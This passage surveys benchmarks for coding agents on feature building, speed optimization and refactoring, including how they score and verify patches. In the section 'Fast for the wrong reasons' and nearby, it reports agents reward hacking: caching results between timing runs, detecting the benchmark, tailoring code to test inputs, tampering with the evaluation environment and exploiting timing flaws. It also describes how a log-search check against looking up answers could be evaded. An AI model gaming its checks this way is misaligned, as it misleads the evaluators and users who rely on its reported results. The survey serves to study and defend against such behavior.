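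The agent may also have seen the answer in training, since the finished code is public. Zhou and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's pass rate hardly depended on when developers first committed the test file. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the earliest files date from 2022 and the model may have seen most of them in training. The low scores are better evidence that Opus 4.5 couldn't simply reproduce these libraries from memory. Zhou and colleagues warn that such leakage could become a bigger problem.

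An agent can also look up the answer, because the evaluation allows internet access. The task statement forbids visiting the original project's page, and a script searches the agent's logs for signs that it read an installed copy of the code. The published search patterns match the command `cat` and messages about reading a file, so an agent that opened the same file with a different command could go undetected. Training would reward looking up the answer whenever it worked, so blocking access would be safer than relying on instructions and log searches.

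### SWE-Flow and the features around the gap

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Flow*, had already used tracing to turn tests into tasks. Their software works out a possible order for building a whole project, starting with the tests that run the fewest functions. Each step covers the functions that the next tests need and earlier steps haven't supplied. In the paging library, the paging tests run three functions and the label tests run five. The first step is `split_items`, `count_pages` and `check_size`, and the second is `range_label`, `page_bounds` and `format_label`. This order is artificial, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and needn't match how the original developers worked.

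For each step, SWE-Flow removes the step's functions from the finished code, and a language model writes a description from the tests. The second step removes the same three functions as FeatureBench did. The first step removes `count_pages`, which the label code still needs, so the agent starts with broken labels. The agent could write a new `split_items` that counts the pages itself and never restore `count_pages`. SWE-Flow would accept this even though the labels still crash, because it runs only the tests for the current step. FeatureBench would have kept `count_pages` if the label tests were among its pass-to-pass tests.

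For SWE-Flow, Zhang and colleagues made 16,061 training tasks from 62 projects and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on them. The model improved on tasks from 12 other projects, ranking second to DeepSeek-V3 when it wrote its edits as replacements and second to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it wrote them as patches. These tasks had the same kind of check, so the result doesn't show whether the model also learned to leave other features intact. The model was trained to imitate reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues propose using the tasks for reinforcement learning but didn't try it.

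*SWE-Dev* offers another 14,000 feature tasks for training, with tests written by the original developers. Zhou and colleagues criticize it too for not checking that existing behavior is preserved. They suggest their own 3,825 environments, which include such checks, could be useful for training, but report no training run.

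## Making code faster: GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency

An optimization task starts from code that already passes its tests, so the verifier has to time the program as well as test it.

Suppose the label function in the paging library recounts the whole list for every page, so labeling every page of a very long list takes 12 seconds. The maintainer counts the list once and reuses the result, which cuts the time to 2.4 seconds, a speedup of 5×. An agent misses the recounting but finds a quicker way to join the pieces of text, which cuts the time to 10 seconds, a speedup of 1.2×. Both patches pass every test, but the tests don't measure speed, so a patch that took 20 seconds would pass too.

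Most programs could run a little faster, so there is no obvious running time at which a patch should pass. Benchmark builders therefore compare the agent's patch with the reference patch, which performance papers usually call the expert's patch. They repeat their measurements to allow for noise.

### What the agent sees and what the benchmark times

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a repository, a build script and one performance test, a short program that uses the slow code. The verifier runs that test and others that the agent never sees. A language model wrote the tests from the expert's commit and the discussion around it. Each test measures running time and compares the program's output with that of the original code.

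*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's own unit tests, which are small tests of individual functions, to check both correctness and speed. The agent gets a list of functions to speed up but not the tests, because a model that saw them might remove any code the tests don't use.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) checks speed and correctness separately. The agent gets a repository and a slow script, called the workload. The verifier times the workload and runs the project's existing tests, which the agent has to find itself.

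| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent sees | What checks correctness | What the benchmark times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 from 10 repositories | Repository, build script, one performance test | Output comparisons in visible and hidden performance tests | The same performance tests |
| SWE-Perf | 140 from 9 repositories | Repository, target functions | Existing unit tests that run those functions | The same unit tests |
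| SWE-fficiency | 498 from 9 repositories | Repository, workload script | Existing unit tests that cover the expert's changes | The workload script |

Unit tests are awkward to time because developers want them to finish quickly. SWE-Perf's tests take 0.28 seconds on average before the optimization, so a 5% gain is 14 milliseconds. SWE-fficiency's workloads average 4.47 seconds.

SWE-fficiency has no hidden performance tests, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerfAgent*. It scores the agent on the same script the agent was given, so an agent could write code that is fast only for that script's inputs. GSO's prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, includes an instruction not to do this, and such code could score poorly on GSO's hidden tests.

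The tasks also differ in patch size and language. Deng and colleagues found that the median expert patch in GSO changes 140 lines, and that 59% of the patches touch languages other than Python, mostly C and C++. In SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 tasks, the median patch changes 20 lines, and 12% of patches touch languages other than Python.

### Building SWE-fficiency in five stages

Ma and colleagues started by collecting pull requests from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing, including numpy, pandas and scipy. Developers of these libraries care about speed and often submit changes just to improve it.

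In the second stage, Ma and colleagues kept pull requests that mentioned words such as "perf" or "speedup", changed the structure of the code, and did not change the tests. They wanted pure optimizations and reasoned that a pull request with new tests probably also adds new behavior. SWE-bench requires a change to the tests, so no task appears in both benchmarks.

The third stage finds the covering tests, which are existing tests that run or refer to the code the expert changed. In the paging library, a test of the label text would be a covering test for the maintainer's optimization, but a test of the spreadsheet exporter's column widths would not. The software finds covering tests by running the whole test suite and recording which lines each test executes. It also includes tests that reach the changed code through other names, and drops any pull request without a covering test. The average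 task has about 54,000 covering tests.

The selected tests cover the code that the expert's patch changed, but the agent may change other code. For example, if the agent sped up the labels by changing a text function that the exporter also used, it could break the exporter without failing any of the selected tests.

In the fourth stage, the team wrote a workload for each task by hand, using the pull request's description and discussion. This takes some understanding of the code, because the workload needs an input that makes the program slow. The team also tried having Gemini 2.5 Flash write the workloads, but 47% of its scripts showed no significant speedup from the expert's patch.

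The last stage runs everything in a controlled environment and keeps a task only if the expert's improvement is more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. If repeated timings of the label code have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the improvement must exceed 0.2 seconds. The maintainer's saving of 9.6 seconds qualifies, but a saving of 0.15 seconds wouldn't, even if it was real. During evaluation, each container has its own processor cores and memory, so tasks running side by side don't slow each other down.

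SWE-Perf uses a more elaborate rule to handle noise. It times each test 20 times before and after the expert's change and discards outliers. It then shortens the old times by 1% and checks whether the new times are still significantly lower. It repeats this with 2%, 3% and so on until the difference is no longer significant, and records the last percentage that passed as the patch's gain on that test. A test enters the benchmark only if this gain is above 5%. SWE-Perf started with 102,241 pull requests and ended with 140 tasks.

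### From running time to score

SWE-fficiency's score for a single task is the speedup ratio:

speedup = time before the patch ÷ time after the patch

speedup ratio = agent's speedup ÷ expert's speedup

For the label code, dividing the agent's 1.2× speedup by the maintainer's 5× gives a ratio of 0.24. The original time cancels out, so dividing the maintainer's 2.4 seconds by the agent's 10 gives the same ratio. A ratio of 1 means the agent's code is as fast as the maintainer's, and a higher ratio means it is faster.

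If the patch fails a test, or the agent submits nothing, the benchmark treats the code as unchanged. Unchanged code has a speedup of 1, so the score is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The agent's correct patch scores only 0.04 more than a patch that breaks the library. A correct patch that slowed the program to 15 seconds would score 0.16, less than the broken patch. On a task where the expert's speedup was only 1.1×, a broken patch would score 0.91.

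To combine the tasks, Ma and colleagues take the harmonic mean, counting every ratio as at least 0.001:

overall score = number of tasks ÷ sum of (1 ÷ speedup ratio)

If two tasks have ratios of 1.0 and 0.1, their reciprocals add up to 11, so the score is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18. The arithmetic mean would be 0.55. An agent can't make up for a very bad result on one task with a very good result on another, because doubling the better ratio to 2.0 raises the harmonic mean only to 0.19, while doubling the worse one to 0.2 raises it to 0.33.

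GSO also compares the agent's time with the expert's, but it scores each task as a pass or a fail. It divides the expert's time by the agent's on each of the task's performance tests and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. The agent passes if the mean is at least 0.95 and all the outputs are correct. Using the harmonic mean keeps a large speedup on one test from hiding a slowdown on another. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of those speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2.

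On a single test like the label workload, the agent's code would have to finish within about 2.53 seconds to pass. At 2.6 seconds, the agent would get no credit, the same as for a broken patch. GSO's main metric, Opt@1, is the share of tasks that an agent passes in one attempt.

### Which agent is best depends on the score

In the original GSO results of 2025, no model passed 5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was later the first to reach 25%, according to an update from GSO. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the public standings as of April 30, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led GSO with 41.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-fficiency with a score of 0.225. All the entries use the OpenHands scaffold.

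The table gives five of the eight models that appear on both leaderboards. The last three columns all come from SWE-fficiency.

| Model | GSO tasks passed | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio | Tasks faster than the expert, of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 |
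| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |

On the median task, Opus 4.5 came within 2% of the expert, and GPT-5.2 beat the expert on just over half the tasks. Ma and colleagues describe the 0.225 as less than a quarter of the expert's speedup on average, which is correct for the harmonic mean but misleading about a typical task.

A few very low ratios explain the difference. On one task, Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134, the ratio it would get for no speedup where the expert achieved about 750×. That task contributes 746 of the sum of about 2,213, or roughly a third. If Opus 4.5 had matched the expert there, its overall score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34. Across the eight models, the ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum.

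To see how much the ranking depends on the penalty, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could count more than twice as much as one where the agent matches the expert. They don't propose 0.5 as the right value. Six of the eight models changed rank. Opus 4.6 moved into first place with 0.952, and Opus 4.5 dropped to third with 0.904.

GPT-5 ranks seventh of the eight models on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards differ on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, that number fell to 6. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the different tasks probably explain much of the rest.

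SWE-Perf's published results are much older. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands averaged a credited gain of 2.26%, compared with 10.85% for the experts. Chen and colleagues could not include SWE-Perf in their comparison of rankings because it had no comparable public data on agents' patches.

### Finding the slow code and not stopping early

Agents often speed up the wrong function. Ma and colleagues divided the experts' gains among the functions the experts had edited, and found that more than 68% came from functions the agents never edited. Agents also tended to stop soon after their first measurable gain. When they fell short of the expert, they had typically used 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions.

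In one pandas task, the old code converted the results of a comparison into slow Python objects. The expert avoided this conversion altogether and got a 20.5× speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided it only for data without missing values and got a 2.3× speedup. Its patch was correct and would help some users, but it scored 0.113.

Deng and colleagues designed PerfAgent to correct these habits. It uses a profiler, a tool that checks 100 times a second which function the program is running. Unlike Python's built-in profiler, this one also covers the compiled C code underneath the Python code. PerfAgent gives the agent a summary of where the program spends its time. Each time the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the project, runs the tests that the changes affect, profiles the result and prompts the agent to improve the patch further. After at most five rounds, it returns the fastest patch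 that passed the tests.

On a numpy task about replacing text in arrays, the agent spent two rounds trying shortcuts in Python, then wrote a dedicated C routine in the third. It reached a 5.87× speedup in the fourth round and fell to 5.85× in the fifth, so PerfAgent returned the fourth version.

In July 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks with PerfAgent and 19.6% with OpenHands. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, PerfAgent raised the share from 26% to 74%. These are shares of tasks, so the 74% can't be compared with the 0.225 above. PerfAgent also cost less and did better than a baseline that used the best of five attempts, chosen with hindsight.

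The GSO result is more convincing than the SWE-fficiency one. PerfAgent chooses among its patches by timing the workload it was given, and SWE-fficiency uses that same workload to score the chosen patch, while on GSO the patch still has to pass hidden tests. Doubling the pass rate with the same model suggests that much of the earlier gap came from poor information and stopping early, not from an inability to write fast code.

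### Fast for the wrong reasons

Timing alone can't show whether code does the work faster or avoids doing it. While SWE-fficiency was being developed, some agents saved results from one timing run to reuse in the next, and others tried to detect when the benchmark was running their code. Ma and colleagues added checks for both. Other agents wrote code that assumed the particular shape or type of the workload's data, so the speedup would disappear if the input changed slightly.

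Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped build GSO, described the same problem that November in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* and introduced a detector that uses GPT-5 to judge patches. GPT-5 is given the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric that distinguishes real improvements from reward hacking. It judges the agent's patch several times independently, and the majority verdict is used.

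The detector flagged about 30% of the models' solutions as reward hacks. Some failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed them. The hacks included storing answers, tailoring code to the test inputs, interfering with the evaluation environment and deleting features that took time to run.

Most of these tricks didn't make the code fast enough to match an expert's. A repost of the article, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, reports that hacks met the 95% threshold on between 1% and 5% of all tasks. That can still be a large part of a low score, since GPT-5 passed only 6.9% of the tasks in total. Penalizing the detected hacks moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth.

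These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand while tuning the detector, which would help them remove false positives but not find the hacks it missed. They also acknowledge that the line between a hack and a legitimate optimization can be unclear. Caching, for example, is an ordinary way to speed up a program, but it counts as cheating if real users wouldn't repeat the same calculation.

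Training can make such tricks common. CUDA-L1, a 2025 project, used reinforcement learning to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Of the 250 kernels it produced, 82 got their measured speed by exploiting a flaw in how they were timed.

Newer benchmarks no longer rely on running time alone. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) runs hidden correctness tests, verifies speedups and audits the agent's actions, after some of the largest speedups turned out to come from exploiting the benchmark. *ISO-Bench* has 54 tasks from two systems for running language models, and it combines measured running time with a model's assessment of the patch.

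### The same patches on other machines

Ma and colleagues found that speedup ratios varied by less than 0.5% between runs on the same type of machine. Other people will use other machines, so Chen and colleagues reran all 740 reference patches from the three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They did three rounds on each type and counted a patch as valid only if it met its own benchmark's entry rule in all 12 replays.

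| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster than the old code every time | Valid every time | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its results varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks. The cause is its tiny speedups, which even a small variation can erase. If the expert's patch has no measurable effect, an agent's score on that task is mostly chance.

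The count of 39 valid patches makes GSO look worse than it is. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test, so a task is disqualified if one test falls short on one machine. Nearly nine in ten of GSO's patches were still faster than the old code in every replay. The audit didn't rerun the agents' patches, so we don't know how much their scores would change. On a different processor, an agent's patch and the expert's may both speed up or both slow down, which would leave the ratio of their times about the same.

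Like MiniMax, SWE-Perf required stable differences in running time, but 129 of its 140 patches failed to meet the rule on every machine. This should worry anyone who makes performance tasks for training from existing tests, as MiniMax does.

In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) measure performance more carefully. They repeat each measurement until the uncertainty in the average is small enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. They use several fresh containers, because the same code can run at a different speed in each, and they count only effects at least twice as large as the noise. Each of their 102 tasks typically has six workloads, with different input sizes or options.

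They also measure memory use, which the other three benchmarks don't. An agent could speed up the paging library by creating every possible label in advance and keeping them all in memory, but the program might then no longer run on a computer with little memory.

The agents in SWE-Opt, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely made the code measurably faster and almost never saved memory. In SWE-fficiency, by contrast, GPT-5.2 matches the expert on the median task. One likely reason for the difference is that SWE-Opt gives agents a description of the task but not the workloads, so they have no slow script to run and must work out for themselves what to measure. They were also limited to 50 steps. Developers who report that a program feels slow often don't specify what to measure either.

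### Choosing a reward for training

All three benchmarks are meant for evaluating agents, and their scores would behave quite differently as training rewards. Like FeatureBench's all-or-nothing scoring, GSO's pass mark doesn't separate better failed attempts from worse ones. If eight attempts at the label task produced speedups between 1.2× and 4.5×, all eight would score zero.

Lowering the pass threshold, which GSO describes as a way to adjust difficulty, would help with training. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks but matched the expert's speedup on fewer than 5%. A training run could start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improved. But the strict threshold also keeps out most reward hacks, so cheating would be easiest at the start of training.

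The speedup ratio distinguishes between all eight attempts, so it is the more informative reward for a single task. It would still need a rule that gives zero to any patch that fails the tests. Otherwise, a patch that breaks the library could score higher than a correct patch that turns out slightly slow.

The ratio also has no upper limit. Training algorithms generally maximize the ordinary average, which lacks the harmonic mean's protection against extreme values. One exploit with a ratio of 50 would count as much as 50 legitimate patches that each matched the expert.

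Capping the ratio at 1 would remove that incentive, but it would also remove any reason to beat the expert. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had stayed valid, and found that at least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of them. No single agent did this on all 384, but the result suggests that agents can already match the expert's speed on many tasks. Rewarding the logarithm of the speedup, which none of these benchmarks tests, might be a reasonable compromise. Every doubling would then earn the same amount, and extreme values would matter less.

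Any graded reward must also ignore differences that are only noise. If eight patches leave the program's speed unchanged, their measured times will still differ by a percent or so. An algorithm that compares the patches with one another would then reinforce the one that measured fastest by chance. Ma and colleagues' rule for selecting tasks could also be applied to rewards, so that a speedup is rewarded only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation of the timings.

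## Refactoring, where behavior can be checked and quality cannot

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what the program does. Developers refactor to make later work easier, for instance by removing duplicated code or splitting up a class that does too much.

Suppose an early version of the paging library calculates the number of pages in two places:

```python
def split_items(items, size):
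    pages = (len(items) + size - 1) // size
    ...

def range_label(items, size, page):
    pages = (len(items) + size - 1) // size
    ...
```

The maintainer moves the calculation into its own function:

```python
def count_pages(items, size):
    return (len(items) + size - 1) // size

def split_items(items, size):
    pages = count_pages(items, size)
    ...

def range_label(items, size, page):
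    pages = count_pages(items, size)
    ...
```

Anyone who later changes how the library counts pages now has to edit one line instead of two. But both versions put 25 items on three pages and pass the existing tests, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. Such tests can't detect a successful optimization either, but the verifier can time the program. It has no comparable way to measure how easy code is to maintain.

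The maintainer could add a test that calls `count_pages`, which would fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet. An agent could pass that test by adding the function and leaving both old calculations in place. The library would then contain three copies of the formula instead of two.

### Turning a refactoring into rules

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that checks the text of the code as well as running it. Its 100 tasks come from large refactorings that human developers made in 87 repositories and six languages. The team found them by searching for commits that edited at least 45 files and had words like "deduplicate" in their messages. The average reference patch changes about 92 files and 2,605 lines.

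The checks are static analysis rules, which are patterns that a program looks for in code without running it. The patterns describe structure, so a rule can allow for different names or line breaks. Additive rules describe code the refactoring should introduce, and reductive rules describe code it should remove. For the paging library, an additive rule might match a call to a shared page-counting function, and two reductive rules might match the old formula, one in `split_items` and one in `range_label`.

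A coding agent writes the rules from the old code and a description of the refactoring. It can't see the reference patch, so it is less likely to copy the maintainer's exact lines. Software then tries each rule on both versions of the code. An additive rule must match nothing in the old version and something in the new one, and a reductive rule must do the reverse. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro removes additive rules that enforce arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. This leaves an average of 18 additive and 63 reductive rules per task.

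The alignment score combines the rules with the project's tests:

alignment = (1 if the tests still pass, otherwise 0) × (rules met ÷ all rules)

For the first factor, the patched code must do no worse on the tests than the worst of ten runs, five of the old code and five of the reference version. This allows for tests that sometimes fail by chance.

If a patch creates `count_pages` but doesn't use it in `range_label`, it meets two of the three rules and scores 0.67. If it also breaks a test, it scores 0. Unchanged code passes the tests but meets none of the rules, so it scores 0 on all 100 tasks.

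The rules can miss unfinished work because an additive rule needs only one match anywhere in the repository. On a task from the database tool Bytebase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met every rule after changing 43 files, although the maintainer had changed 51.

### Following instructions and choosing what to change

CodeTaste gives each task in two forms. In the Instructed Track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long. In the Open Track, it gets a description of about 38 characters that names only a general area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

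The Open Track has three modes. In the first, the agent starts editing directly. In the second, it writes a plan and then carries it out. In the third, it writes several plans, and a model that has read the full description picks the one closest to the human refactoring. The table gives average alignment scores.

| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, one plan | Open, closest of several plans |
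|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With full instructions, GPT-5.2 met 89% of the rules and kept the tests passing on 76% of the tasks, compared with 67% and 43% for Sonnet 4.5. Thillen and colleagues found that Sonnet often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, whereas GPT-5.2 made many separate edits. GPT-5.2's method was safer but cost more, at $5.17 per task compared with $3.46 for Sonnet.

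Agents broke less in the Open Track because they attempted smaller changes. When GPT-5.2 edited directly, it kept the tests passing on 87% of the tasks, but it changed about a third as many lines as with full instructions. In one task from Mockito, a Java testing library, the human developers had split a large package into five smaller ones and renamed several classes. When asked to improve the organization and naming, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected misspelled class names. Planning made three of the models' patches two to three times as large and nearly doubled GPT-5.2's alignment.

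### Other good designs

One objection to CodeTaste is that it rewards only one of the several ways a developer could improve the same code. Sonnet 4.5 met every rule on the Bytebase task when it had the full instructions. In the Open Track, the request was only "Refactor routing system". Sonnet reorganized routing in the server, while the maintainers had renamed the routes in the web interface. Sonnet scored zero, although the request did not mention the web interface.

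The same agents can do very well when the request makes it fairly clear what to change. For gqlgen, a Go library, the request was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". The human developers had replaced an old way of writing a type with its newer name. When the agents edited the code directly, GPT-5.2 met every rule and Sonnet 4.5 met 93.3% of them. A low score in the Open Track may therefore be due as much to a vague request as to poor judgment.

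An agent can also find the right problem but solve it differently from the developers. The developers of the AWS command-line tool had moved their tests from an outside package to Python's built-in equivalent. Sonnet 4.5 did this in 144 of 178 test files, but imported the built-in module directly instead of through the project's own helper. It met only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it hadn't finished and partly because some rules required the helper. Thillen and colleagues themselves call this "a bit harsh".

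They acknowledge that their score misses some valid refactorings, and they use flexible patterns and the Gemini filter to reduce the problem. A human expert checked the filter on 30 additive rules and agreed with it on 24, but considered 5 of the 19 rules that Gemini had kept too restrictive. At that rate, about a quarter of the additive rules would penalize legitimate alternatives. Additive rules make up 22% of the total, so that would be about 6% of all rules, though the effect on a single task could be much larger.

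When GPT-5.2 edited directly, it met only 10.3% of the reductive rules, which any design could satisfy by removing the old patterns, so restrictive additive rules can't explain most of the fall from 69.6% to 7.9%. The agents seem to have usually changed something else altogether. The score doesn't measure whether their choices were worse than the maintainers'. CodeTaste also has no baseline from a second developer given the same short request, so nobody knows how far 7.9% is below a skilled human's score.

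### Rubrics and planted flaws

A model acting as judge can accept a design that no rule anticipated. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, combines such a judge with tests. Software engineers wrote its 284 tasks: 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings. The refactoring tasks state what the agent should restructure, and 64% also specify the interface, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the developers had in mind.

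Refactoring tasks have an average of 18 tests and 17 rubric items each. The judge marks every item yes or no based on the agent's patch. The mandatory items cover whether the agent achieved the stated restructuring, deleted the old code and avoided known bad practices. The patch must satisfy all of these and pass the tests. Items about documentation don't affect the score.

For the paging library, the mandatory items might be that both functions share one calculation and that no copy of the old formula remains. A judge could accept a shared function with any name, or a method in a class, but would reject a patch that left a copy of the old formula.

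The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 48.6% of the refactoring tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 in Codex with 44.3%. If tests had been the only check, the models would have passed 60 to 80%. Much of the difference came from unfinished restructuring and leftover code. One task in the load-testing tool k6 was to replace two old methods with a single new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. Its version also reran the same code instead of reusing a saved result, which a hidden test detected.

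Requiring every item makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a task had 15 mandatory items and the judge had an independent 99% chance of marking each one correctly, a perfect refactoring would pass only 86% of the time. Three experts reviewed the tasks, and Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any rubric item that at least two of the experts considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. The judge can still misapply the remaining items. The team also validated the judge's grading and recommends comparing only scores from the same version of the judge.

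For *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent add flaws to clean code from seven Python projects, so they know exactly what is wrong in each case. Each flaw is a code smell, the usual term for a structural flaw that makes software harder to maintain. In the paging example, the agent would start with `count_pages` and copy its formula into every function that uses it. The tests must still pass after the change, and the original code serves as the reference solution. This produced 294 cases with seven kinds of flaw, including unused code, classes that do too much, and designs in which one change requires edits in many places.

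In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and scaffold, the refactored code passed all its tests in more than 80% of cases. It is hard to tell from these pass rates which agents refactor well, so a model judge also grades each patch on code quality, structure, coordination across files and removal of the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code scaffold scored highest on removing the flaw, but only 50.34 out of 100, even though its code passed the tests in 93.9% of cases.

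Agents did worst when the flaw required changes in many places. These cases involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet 4.5, running in OpenHands, edited only 2.7. The 20-minute limit per task also caused many failures, so the scores understate what these models could do with more time.

The judge gave the original clean code between 96 and 99 out of 100 on the four aspects, so it can evidently recognize the known solution. But the scores don't show how it would rate a different solution of equal quality. The judge also reads an analysis of how the flaw got into the code, which might make it favor patches that simply undo the change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and report no comparison with human reviewers.

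### Large refactorings checked only by tests

*SWE-Bench ProMax*, released in August 2026, doesn't measure quality, so its evaluation depends entirely on its tests. It cites an OpenAI audit that found flawed tests or task descriptions in nearly 60% of the unsolved SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. Some tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need, and others checked behavior that the task never mentioned.

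To avoid these defects, experts rewrote every task description and removed both kinds of test. They kept 170 of 29,782 candidate commits, from 70 repositories in seven languages. The team excluded tasks confined to one file, and the average reference patch changes 262 lines in 11.5 source files. One of the largest tasks, moving NASA's F Prime flight software to a new shared header, affects 244 files.

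The final review is meant to ensure that the tests pass if and only if the agent has carried out the refactoring correctly. Tests can detect that a new function is missing or that another file still calls a function that no longer exists, but they can't detect a duplicate formula that still works. An agent that forgot to use `count_pages` in `range_label` would therefore pass, although it would lose marks in CodeTaste and SWE Atlas.

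GPT-5.2 in OpenHands had the best result, solving 41.2% of the tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold, it solved 21.8%. The team found that patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 often edited the central files correctly but missed others that depended on them. About 90% of the agents' patches changed ten files or fewer, whereas the same share of human patches changed up to about 20 files. Incomplete refactoring is also a common failure in SWE Atlas and SmellBench, so it is probably a real weakness and not a side effect of one scoring method.

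### The same behavior at a different speed

A refactoring can preserve every result and still make the program slower. In October, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) released *FRONTIERREFACTOR*, a benchmark that requires the new code to be faster. They argue that companies rarely risk changing working code for style alone and refactor mainly to reduce running time and computing costs.

The 60 tasks range from short routines to whole repositories. Half ask the agent to improve code in its existing language, and half to rewrite it in another. Each submission must first comply with rules about permitted libraries and cheating, then behave like the original program, and finally run faster by more than the measurement noise. Unchanged code scores zero. There is no reference patch, because the verifier compares everything with the original code.

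Six agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The new code preserved the program's behavior in 774 of them. Of those, 329 were measurably faster, 237 showed no difference beyond noise, and 208 (19.3% of all runs) were slower. One rewritten C++ image parser ran at about a thirtieth of its original speed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest overall success rate, at 40.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 34.4%.

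Across the 60 tasks, the correlation between how often agents preserved behavior and how often they achieved a verified speedup was 0.042, practically zero. But the benchmark combines two very different kinds of task, which could hide a correlation within each kind. When agents kept the same language, they preserved behavior in 86.5% of runs but succeeded overall in only 17.8%. When they changed languages, they preserved behavior less often, in about 57% of runs, but succeeded overall in 43.1%, largely because compiled languages such as Rust and Go tend to run faster. The 445 submissions that preserved behavior without a verified speedup are better evidence than the correlation that passing tests doesn't guarantee a speedup.

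Agents did better when they could see their results. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its measured speedup after each attempt on 25 of the tasks, and the number of successes rose from four in the first round to ten in the third.

None of this measures maintainability. The fastest version of a function may be the hardest one to read, and FrontierRefactor would still accept it.

### Rewarding quality in training

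Thillen and colleagues report that OpenAI has said it trains models on large refactorings but hasn't disclosed how it evaluates them. They suggest that CodeTaste could supply a training signal, although they didn't train a model with it.

The Instructed Track seems better suited to providing a training reward than the Open Track. The agent knows what it has to build, the rules give partial credit, and any patch that breaks the tests scores zero. A reward based on the Open Track would teach a model to guess what a particular maintainer did, and would have given Sonnet's server routing zero regardless of its quality. In either track, the rules would have to stay hidden from the agent, which could otherwise satisfy an additive rule with a single unused example of the new pattern.

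A judge with a rubric is fairer to other designs, but training would reinforce any habit that gets an unmet item marked as met. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that models may overfit to the wording of the rubrics and recommend keeping SWE Atlas out of training.

Wang and colleagues propose using FrontierRefactor's graded score to guide training. A patch that changes the program's behavior gets less than 0.5. One that preserves it gets 0.5 plus half its speedup ratio, up to a maximum of 1.5. An agent that renames one variable and leaves the speed unchanged would score 1.0, and one that halves the program's speed would score 0.75. An ambitious rewrite that breaks a single edge case would score less than either, so the reward encourages trivial edits. Giving no reward for patches without a verified speedup would remove that incentive.

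For maintainability, a reasonable reward might use tests to reject broken code, reductive rules to find leftover code, and a judge only for the new structure, whose quality neither tests nor rules can settle. Before using the judge in training, developers would still need to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers on refactorings that differ from the reference.

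## Upgrading languages and dependencies: MigrationBench

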